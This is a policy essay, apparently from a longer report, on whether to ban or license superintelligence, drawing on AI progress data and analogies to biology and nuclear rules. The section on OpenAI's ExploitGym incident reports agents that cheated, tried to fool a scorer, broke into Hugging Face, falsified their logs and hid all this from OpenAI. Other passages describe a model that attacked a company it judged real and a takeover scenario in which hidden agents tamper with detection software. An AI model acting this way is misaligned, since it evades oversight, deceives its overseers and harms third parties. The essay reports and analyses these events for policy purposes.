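On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and revise those limits over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure, which shows how well a model predicts text.

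To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of those probabilities, which is found by multiplying them together and taking a root. If the model gave the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8, the product is 1/16 and its square root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The model would get the same score if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every word with certainty would score 1.

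Perplexity is attractive to a regulator because it is a single number that a company can track throughout training, without waiting for a finished product. More efficient training methods lower the score just as extra computing does, so a perplexity limit would not weaken as methods improve, the way a compute threshold does. Companies could also set the first limit below the best existing model's score, so that it would not cover today's AI.

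Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led early research on how predictably perplexity improves with computing power, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He also warned that the measure is easy to game and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at a task.

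The most serious problem is that a company can reward a model for breaking into practice computers until it becomes a much better hacker, without making it any better at predicting the next word of a novel. The model would become more dangerous while the company stayed within the limit on prediction scores. A developer could also easily worsen its score on purpose by leaving some kinds of text out of the training data. Two companies that divide words into pieces differently will get different scores on the same passage unless testers correct for it.

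A court could not determine from a model's perplexity whether the model can overthrow a government, but perplexity could still be useful as an early warning that a model deserves closer examination. That is also the best use of a compute threshold.

### What the federal renaming does to the word

Legislators are trying to narrow the meaning of "superintelligence", but the Trump administration has widened it. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the word "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", and that US documents would call AI "super intelligence" from then on. He hoped other countries would do the same, Common Dreams reports, and his order followed a week later.

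The renaming should make little difference in court, because it changed no statute. If Congress bans "artificial superintelligence" and defines it, judges will apply that definition even if a government website uses the term for a spam filter.

Politicians already use the word "superintelligence" to mean different things. In one speech, Trump said, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Casar answered that experts warned superintelligence could kill countless people and that Trump wanted to encourage it. Trump was talking about AI in general, and Casar about machines beyond human control. A voter who hears of a bill to ban superintelligence may reasonably think it would ban the chatbot on their phone, and a foreign diplomat who reads an American promise to promote "super intelligence" has to work out which kind is meant. Drafters could avoid some of this confusion by giving the banned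 technology a neutral name, such as "covered system", and specifying what it covers in the definition.

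## Whether the danger is too speculative to legislate for

Even a well-drafted ban could target a danger that never comes. Castro raised this objection to the Sanders–Casar bill, calling many of the worst risks of advanced AI speculative. People who agree with him may doubt that superintelligence is coming, that it would escape human control, or that the result would be a catastrophe. The ban's supporters need all three to be likely enough to worry about, and the evidence for each is weaker than for the one before.

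### Whether superintelligence is coming

The evaluator METR tracks AI progress by measuring each model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that METR estimates would take a skilled person an hour. Most of the tasks are in software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

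At this rate, doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year and reach roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by late 2027. Growth may slow, however. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forecast from early 2026, expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizable share of their computing power for reinforcement learning. As of METR's November figures, growth had not yet slowed.

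A model that finishes a week's work half the time is also far less dependable than a good employee, and most of METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that real work is much messier, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle inside the company at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly than METR's chart would suggest. But four months is a short period, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest.

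That evidence comes from METR's November study of Anthropic, for which it had access to the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of test scores since October 2025 ran at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It roughly estimated that AI's help with research accounted for 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

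People still direct this research and use the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The company as a whole has sped up only about twofold, so if the staff estimates are even roughly right, something other than the speed of individual researchers must be limiting its progress.

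Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, saying it could help other developers. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and was not confident. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR also warned the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks. Still, the result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

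The best evidence on the other side is a test that the research group Epoch AI described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes Kapoor and his colleagues' rejected papers, which are further evidence on this side.

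METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible, because an assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double a laboratory's pace without having good research ideas of its own. Epoch AI's test is evidence against the claim that AI can already replace the researchers, which recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense would require. It tells us less about next year, because both models were among the best available only a few months ago and others have already overtaken them.

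Forecasters interpret the same evidence very differently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in November that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He had earlier thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, recorded for Patel's podcast later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

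Erdil, a sceptic in this debate, still forecasts a one-in-five chance of something like superintelligence within little more than two years. The US government took longer than that to write its first policy on gain-of-function research after pausing funding for it. Superintelligence may not come soon, but a legislature that dismisses the possibility is disagreeing with sceptics such as Erdil as well as with enthusiasts.

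### What happened at OpenAI

The second claim is that people would lose control of such a system. Until 2026 the evidence was mostly theory and laboratory demonstrations. Then several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

The most serious case was the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. They were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and a mistake had made some of the tasks impossible.

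*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found. One agent that could not solve its task set up the unauthorised message board, and within four hours the agents using it had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating, and spent the following days looking for ways to fool it. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked. They took source code and other information from the company, and did much of the work within 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone).

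Some agents abandoned their tasks and ended their runs early to collect information for the others. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents falsified part of the record of their actions, though the examples the investigators saw were small and easy to notice. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes agents that acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking a real company was outside their assignment. Most of them carried on, and although a handful considered telling OpenAI, none did.

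People at OpenAI had warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed that models under test were reaching the internet. The company blocked that access, but agents found other ways out through May and June. In early July they sent so much traffic through an internal system that it failed and had to be rebuilt, but the managers who handled the failure did not know about the message board, according to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*.

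The public account is incomplete. OpenAI let three outside researchers into its offices for a total of six days and limited their work to one week of a two-month episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. They had more than 1,000 very long transcripts to read, so they used AI, and METR's chief scientist found that the AI readers were often fooled by the agents' reasoning. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own computers, but the investigators could not study that part of the incident. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks it is probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

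### Configuration failures or a warning

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records and found six, across three incidents, in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but an error involving Irregular, an outside testing company, had left a connection open. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and the model attacked the real one. Meta and OpenAI each disclosed a similar incident a week later, and both also involved Irregular.

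Irregular said the Meta incident "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026). On this reading, the models did as they were told and people connected them to the wrong network. Anthropic at first called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the set-up was more at fault than the model's aims. Engadget similarly describes the Hugging Face attack as a failure of safeguards in a research setting, and says it does not mean AI is about to take over.

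This explains a good deal, but some details don't fit. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out that the company it was attacking was probably real and kept going, in some runs reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise anyway. Another Anthropic model reached the same conclusion about its target and stopped. Both had the same faulty connection, so the connection can't account for the difference. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, so there was no configuration error when that model took a series of unauthorised actions. Lrytas' *„Meta“ teigia, kad jos DI modelis prisijungė prie interneto* (2026) reports that it sent private messages from fake accounts that imitated real people.

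By the end of August, Anthropic had revised its view. It still blamed poor operational security, but now also blamed two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026). In May, METR had already documented 44 cases across the major developers, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide evidence, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

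Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that ran agents a million times under the same conditions would expect about 43. The rate in daily use should be lower, because ordinary customers do not use models with the safeguards off, but nobody outside the companies knows how much lower.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, takes the most alarmed view of the Hugging Face attack. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that earlier cases of cheating typically involved a single agent that edited a test or looked up an answer. Compared with those, Cotra thinks, the July incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to AI taking over. No scale exists for checking that impression. Cotra also made a testable prediction, that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning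 copies of themselves that run inside an AI company without its staff's knowledge.

One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that sending messages and hiding information helped. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same account, treating persistence as a valuable trait that can make misalignment worse. This is probably right about the motive, but it shouldn't be very reassuring. Yudkowsky, Soares and others who fear superintelligence don't think it would need to hate people to be dangerous. They expect it to pursue some goal so effectively that it works around anyone in the way. A company can't simply remove persistence, because customers want agents that don't give up.

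The incidents show that models now sometimes break rules they can state, that many of them will cooperate in doing so, and that skilled companies can miss it for weeks. They do not prove that a superintelligence would escape, because these systems were far from superintelligent and, as far as anyone has shown, none got permanently beyond human control. After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that they did not establish an industry pattern but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Several more disclosures have followed.

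Axios reported on 24 November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). According to Axios, these models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, and others think training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Employees see evidence that outsiders don't, which is a reason to take their concerns seriously, but it also means outsiders can't judge whether they are right.

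If the incidents were mostly configuration failures, they are a stronger argument for licensing than for doing nothing, because a regulator can require a company to check its network connections and read its own alarms. They are a much weaker argument for a ban, which is hard to justify if better-run laboratories would solve the problem.

### Whether losing control would be a catastrophe

A system could escape and do only modest damage, as happened in July. Cotra imagines a longer path to catastrophe, in which a hidden group of agents interferes with the software meant to detect it, recruits newer and more capable models as the company develops them, and gradually takes over the company's research. Meanwhile, governments and armies come to depend on those models, and the agents can then seize power by force.

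People could break this chain at several points, for instance by finding the hidden agents or by refusing to hand military systems over to AI. Cotra replies that the July agents were barely trying to hide from human investigators, and that later ones may hide better. No incident has settled the matter, so legislators have to rely on expert opinion.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Its best-known result, cited in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, is an estimated 50 percent chance that AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5 percent.

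These numbers are less reliable than they look. Only about 15 percent of the people contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. The wording also made a large difference. Respondents gave 2047 as the date when machines would do every *task* better than people, but 2116 as the date when machines could fully automate every *occupation*. A separate group was asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. That is twice the figure for AI causing it in any way, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. The answers also predate almost everything else in this section, and people who are skilled at building AI may not be skilled at predicting disasters.

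The Forecasting Research Institute tried to deal with that last problem. In a 2022 tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), it paid specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events, to debate for months. The debate hardly changed anyone's mind. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

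Superforecasters have earned some trust, but mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two and resemble past events. They underestimated AI, giving it a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists gave it 8.6 percent, and it reached that standard in July 2025. However, people can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that society would survive it.

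Another objection is that the warnings are a kind of advertising, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Lrytas, citing the BBC, reports that some commentators questioned the timing of the summer's disclosures because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations of around $1 trillion each. Anthropic was also preparing to go public when it invited METR in.

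The suspicion is reasonable, and it is a good reason to discount an executive's unsupported statement about how powerful the next model will be. It is a weaker reason to discount the incidents. Hugging Face was attacked, METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for investigating, and a company gains little with investors by admitting that it ignored signs of trouble for weeks. The suspicion also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell issue the same warnings. The companies' control over the evidence is a bigger problem than their motives. The Indian Express reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, believes the OpenAI incident was unprecedented but cannot be sure, because reporting such incidents is voluntary. He wants to make it mandatory. That would have few drawbacks under any of the four positions, and it would reduce the need to speculate.

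### The precedent of mirror life

Biologists have already faced the question of whether to forbid something nobody has made, the mirror bacterium. Most of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right glove. Proteins in every known organism are built from left-handed amino acids, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

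In December 2024, 38 scientists urged the world not to create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life (Adamala and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might go unnoticed in people, animals and plants. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it either. It might spread through much of the living world with little to stop it. The scientists thought building one would take at least another decade, and some of them, including Kate Adamala, had been working towards it. They recommended that nobody be allowed to try unless there was compelling evidence that mirror life would be safe. In line with that advice, the US policy of July 2026 denies federal money for such work.

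Governments sometimes act against a danger that is years away and has never hurt anyone. The reasoning also resembles the case against superintelligence, because in both cases people consider the most informative experiment too dangerous to run.

The evidence on mirror life is better than the evidence on superintelligence in one respect, because biologists can safely test individual steps in the argument that it is dangerous. Chemists can make mirror-image proteins, and have found that these are hard for the body's enzymes to break down and provoke only a weak immune response. Weaker AI models may be a much poorer guide to superintelligence than these proteins are to mirror life.

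People would also lose little by giving up mirror bacteria. Their main use would be to manufacture mirror-image molecules for medicines, and chemists can already make many of those without living cells, work that Adamala and colleagues wanted to continue. No company's future depended on mirror bacteria, and no army wanted them. A ban on superintelligence would require people to give up far more, so it needs a stronger case than the one that sufficed for mirror life.

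### How likely a disaster has to be

How strong a case a legislature needs before it regulates superintelligence depends partly on a calculation of probabilities. Courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt before they imprison someone because they are judging what that person did. Safety rules concern future events, so legislators have to act on probabilities. If they waited for proof that superintelligence would escape, they could not act until it had escaped. They also cannot act on every danger that nobody can rule out, because they would have to ban almost everything.

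A simple rule falls between these extremes. Let *p* be the chance of disaster without a ban, *L* the loss if it happens, *e* the share of the risk that the ban removes, and *C* the ban's cost. The ban prevents an expected loss of *e* × *p* × *L*, so it is worth having if that exceeds *C*. Rearranged, it pays if:

*p* > *C* / (*eL*)

Suppose the disaster would do 100 times as much harm as the ban, so *C* = 1 and *L* = 100. A ban that removes half the risk (*e* = 0.5) is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1/50, or 2 percent. A weaker ban that removes only a tenth of the risk (*e* = 0.1) is worthwhile if the chance is above 1/10, or 10 percent. The 5 percent median in Grace and colleagues' survey would justify the first ban but not the second.

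The rule can also be turned round, to ask how bad a disaster would have to be, compared with the cost of a ban, for somebody with a given estimate to favour one:

| Estimate of the chance | Loss needed if the ban removes half the risk | Loss needed if it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, 0.01% | 20,000 times the cost | 100,000 times |
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | about 530 times | about 2,600 times |
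| AI specialists in the tournament, 3% | about 67 times | about 330 times |
| Surveyed AI researchers, 5% | 40 times | 200 times |
| Tegmark, 90% | about 2 times | about 11 times |

The estimates are for slightly different events. Tegmark's, for instance, is the chance of losing control, which is not necessarily the chance of a catastrophe. But the table makes it easier to see what people disagree about. Someone who thinks a disaster would end humanity may consider even a ratio of 20,000 small. Ball's own estimate would then support an effective ban.

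That is also where the rule becomes unreliable. If *L* is large enough, even a tiny probability will justify any measure. It would even justify contradictory measures, because someone can always describe a scenario in which the ban itself causes the disaster, for example by leaving superintelligence to the least careful developer. In that scenario *e* is negative, and no value of *p* makes the ban worthwhile.

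*p* combines the three claims. It is the chance that superintelligence arrives, multiplied by the chance that it would then escape, multiplied by the chance that an escape would be catastrophic. If those chances are 50, 20 and 20 percent, *p* is 2 percent. If they are 50, 50 and 40 percent, *p* is 10 percent. These two values of *p* are the thresholds above, and few people could say with confidence which set of chances is nearer the truth.

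The rule also ignores that a ban may harm some people and benefit others. A patient could die waiting for a drug that better AI would have found, while much of the benefit may go to people not yet born. The rule also assumes that legislators can decide only once, when in practice they could wait a year for better evidence. Waiting is sensible if a clear warning will come in time, but a serious mistake if, as Cotra fears, July's warning was the last.

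The rule also compares a ban only with doing nothing. Suppose a licensing system would remove 40 percent of the risk at a cost of 0.3, while a ban would remove 50 percent at a cost of 1. With *L* still at 100, the ban is better than nothing once *p* passes 2 percent. But it removes only 10 percentage points more of the risk than licensing does, at an extra cost of 0.7, so it is better than licensing only when *p* is above 7 percent. Someone who puts the danger at 5 percent should therefore prefer licensing.

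## How far superintelligence resembles biological weapons, and what biology's rules have cost

That calculation needs figures for how much risk a rule removes and how much the rule costs. Nobody has them for superintelligence, because no country has yet banned it or required a licence for it. Governments have restricted dangerous biology for half a century, and people on every side of the AI debate draw on that experience. How much of it applies to superintelligence depends on how alike the two are and on which part of biology is being compared.

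### Five points of comparison

The table separates biological weapons from viruses that scientists make more dangerous in order to study them. The last column is a forecast, since nobody is known to have built a superintelligence.

| | Biological weapon | Virus enhanced for research | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful value | None as a weapon | Some knowledge, though scientists dispute how much | Possibly enormous |
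| Can the law separate it from useful work? | Usually, by purpose | Partly, by the expected result | With difficulty, since the same training can improve both |
| Can it spread or act without its maker? | It spreads if it is contagious | It may spread | It might copy itself and make plans |
| Main danger | Deliberate use | Accident | Either |
| Do states want it? | Most have given it up | Only as research | Yes, if they expect to control it |

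The biggest difference is that superintelligence could have great peaceful value and biological weapons have none, which weakens the case for a ban. Giving up anthrax bombs deprived no patient of a treatment, but a ban on superintelligence might deprive people of treatments that nobody would find in their lifetimes without it.

The danger is also harder to separate from the benefit in AI than in biology. Bill Gates wrote in August 2026 that AI's positive capabilities are hard to separate from its dangerous ones, and gave the design of new diseases as an example. Wain-Hobson replies that the separation is simple in biology, because scientists choose what to make. The researchers who altered bird flu in 2011 could have selected a virus that spread easily but was harmless, which would have proved the same point. AI developers have less choice, because training that makes a model better at programming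 tends to make it better at hacking too.

A superintelligence might act on its own, which strengthens the case for a ban. A virus can spread without its maker, but it can't look for a gap in a quarantine. OpenAI's agents looked for ways out of their test and found several. A much more capable system might be harder to contain than any microbe. However, it would need chips and electricity that people own, whereas a virus only needs people to infect.

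Another difference is that harmful microbes usually exist in nature, while AI exists only if people build it, as Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out. Biologists therefore have to study some dangerous microbes. Wain-Hobson gives the example of an outbreak of Andes hantavirus on a cruise ship that had sailed from Tierra del Fuego. Scientists could reassure the public because they already knew that the virus doesn't pass easily between people. Superintelligence won't arise naturally, so preparing for it is a poor reason to build it, though a better one if a rival country is building it anyway.

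Accidents can matter as much as bad intentions in both fields. The last person to die of smallpox was Janet Parker, a medical photographer in England, who caught it in 1978 while working one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. Countries later destroyed their stocks or moved them to two laboratories, and nobody is known to have caught smallpox since. Strict limits on who may hold the virus did little harm to medicine, because vaccination had already wiped out the disease and the rules covered only one virus.

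The Hoover Institution adds that the laboratory below Parker's darkroom was rushing to finish its research before it had to close. Investigators never settled how the virus reached her, so it is unknown whether the deadline contributed to her death. Still, anyone drafting an AI ban with a start date should consider that companies might rush to complete their riskiest training runs before it takes effect.

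### Why governments gave up germ weapons

When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, many of his advisers thought them of little military use. Germs take days to make anyone ill, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had good reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap alternative. Others thought germs could be useful, because American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that they could work over large areas.

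The history of chemical weapons suggests that military usefulness mattered a great deal. Britain proposed in 1968 negotiating on biological weapons separately, because an agreement on chemical weapons looked much further away. Several governments considered chemical weapons valuable in battle, and the treaty banning them did not open for signature until 1993, 21 years after the Biological Weapons Convention. Not every government agreed that biological weapons had little military use, since the Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly kept a large programme.

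Few governments think advanced AI is useless. Trump thinks whoever wins AI wins. Each step towards superintelligence can also earn a company money, whereas an army that improved an anthrax bomb had nothing to sell. Wain-Hobson contrasts mirror bacteria, which no powerful institution backed, with research that made viruses more dangerous. Senior NIH officials supported that research, and the dispute over it has lasted some 15 years.

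Tegmark and Scher would answer that an uncontrolled superintelligence is useless to its owner, which resembles the complaint that germs might drift back over the troops who released them. But generals could study that risk in field trials, while a government can't safely test whether a superintelligence would turn against it. Nixon also still had nuclear weapons when he gave up biological weapons. A country that gives up superintelligence may have nothing comparable to fall back on if its rival builds one and controls it.

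### A weapon or a dangerous experiment

People who compare superintelligence to biological weapons often merge two analogies, one to the weapons treaty and one to the rules on gain-of-function research. Whether the treaty allows somebody to have a microbe depends on their purpose. Under a law modelled on it, a company that wanted superintelligence to cure cancer would have a legitimate purpose. The gain-of-function rules apply even to scientists with legitimate purposes, because an enhanced virus is dangerous whatever they made it for.

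Campaigners who cite the weapons treaty usually fear that a well-meaning company will lose control of something it builds, which is the kind of danger that gain-of-function rules address. The treaty does little about that danger even in biology. Wain-Hobson, in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, notes that neither the treaty nor institutional review boards stopped several American university laboratories from adapting bird flu viruses to people. The same essay discusses an interview in which Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, said that "do not make a biological weapon" is too broad an instruction for AI companies. They would still have to decide which information is dangerous.

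Tegmark's phrase "digital gain-of-function research" therefore fits the fear of losing control better than a comparison with anthrax bombs does. In both gain-of-function and superintelligence research, researchers add an ability to something that might escape, and they may not know what they have made until they test it. Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins immunologist, says researchers can't always predict an experiment's result, which is why they do the experiment.

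The phrase "gain of function" can also cover far too much. Organisms often gain new abilities naturally, as the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes, and scientists cause such changes on purpose. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* adds that most uses of the technique are benign and uncontroversial. Almost every training run gives an AI model a new or stronger ability, so a law against "gain of function" in AI would have to specify which abilities it covered.

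People who accept the analogy may still want a different remedy. The Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* approves of ending federal money for dangerous virus research and describes recent AI incidents as that industry's own "lab leaks". But it rejects an equally extreme approach to AI and asks the government for guardrails based on a realistic view of costs and benefits. These positions are consistent if AI's benefits are much larger than those of virus research. The likeness between the two fields therefore isn't enough to decide whether to ban superintelligence or license it.

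### What the nuclear comparison adds

Superintelligence is like nuclear weapons, and unlike germ weapons, in that states want it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. A common justification for the comparison in these works is that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter to national strategy and could do harm on a global scale.

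The same writers acknowledge large differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Software is harder to find and count than uranium, and AI develops faster. Governments controlled the first nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI. The bombing of Hiroshima convinced almost everyone that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and no event has done that for AI.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. For example, it gives writers a vocabulary. Some have adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which countries deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to attack the computing facilities it requires.

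The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. According to one of the reviewed studies, the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to preserve America's lead. An American proposal to freeze AI while American companies are ahead could be rejected for the same reason. Hatz notes, however, that it is easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI because great powers once discussed such a plan.

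Hatz looked only for works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. The review is a good guide to how these writers use the comparison, but it can't show how many others considered it and found it unhelpful.

The nuclear treaty that did succeed, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, may be a limited precedent for superintelligence. One study in the review argues that the treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. The treaty allowed five countries to keep their nuclear weapons. A similar treaty might reduce the misuse of superintelligence by keeping it in few hands. It would not be enough if the system could escape its owners' control, because then it would be dangerous for even one owner to have it.

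Hatz found more optimism in studies of domestic safety rules. Several of these studies recommend the method Tegmark borrows from nuclear power regulators. The history of nuclear power regulation supports licensing more than a ban.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets because flu affects them much as it affects people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The teams wanted to find out whether it could evolve to spread easily between people, and they sent their results to *Science* and *Nature*.

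In December 2011 a board that advises the US government on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. In January flu researchers agreed to pause similar experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Officials found no workable way to send the missing details only to scientists who needed them. The board then had to choose between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024).

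By the time the board met in March 2012, both teams had revised their papers, and Fouchier had explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both were in print by the end of June. The government issued its policy on dual-use research the same week the board met.

The board made its decision too late, because the viruses already existed and Fouchier had described his results at a conference the previous September. A regulator that first examines an AI model just before its release is in much the same position. But the regulator could let the company sell access to the model without publishing its parameters, an option the board didn't have.

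People still disagree about whether the papers were worth the risk. Supporters say laboratories can now check bird samples for the mutations the teams identified. Biosafety Now's *Chilled Virology* says the papers never delivered what their backers had promised, a prediction of the next pandemic strain that would allow drugs and vaccines to be ready in advance. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) leaves open whether such work will ever help scientists anticipate dangerous changes. Grinbaum and Adomaitis are suspicious of how scientists justify it. They recall that the team that rebuilt the 1918 flu virus, in a paper published in 2005, cited "historical curiosity" and added the aim of protecting public health only in a late revision.

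Nobody is known to have used the bird flu papers to cause an outbreak either. The 14 years without one are reassuring but weak evidence, because even the critics expected such an outbreak to be rare.

### What registration cost anthrax research

M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues tried to measure how much the select agent rules hindered research in a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the rules in 2001 and 2002. For contrast, they looked at *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that the rules did not cover.

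The main measure was papers published per million dollars of US government funding. By that measure, research on the two listed microbes became roughly two to five times as expensive. Scientists who studied them also left the field faster than those who studied *Klebsiella*.

However, the total number of papers rose, more scientists joined the field, and the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. The rules made the research less efficient but did not drive it out of the country's laboratories, which some scientists had feared would happen.

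The rules probably do not account for the whole rise in cost. After the anthrax attacks, Congress spent far more on defences against biological weapons, and some of that money went on secure buildings. A field that suddenly receives a lot of money often produces fewer papers per dollar for a while. The study also couldn't count any thefts or attacks that the rules prevented.

The figure does not apply to AI. Frontier developers spend much of their money on computing, so vetting staff and guarding a model might add only a small percentage to their costs. The same requirements would take up a much larger share of the budget of a university group with a few rented chips.

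### The projects NIH stopped in 2025

President Trump's May 2025 order used a much broader category than the select agent list. In June, NIH announced that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest. In July, it suspended about 40 projects.

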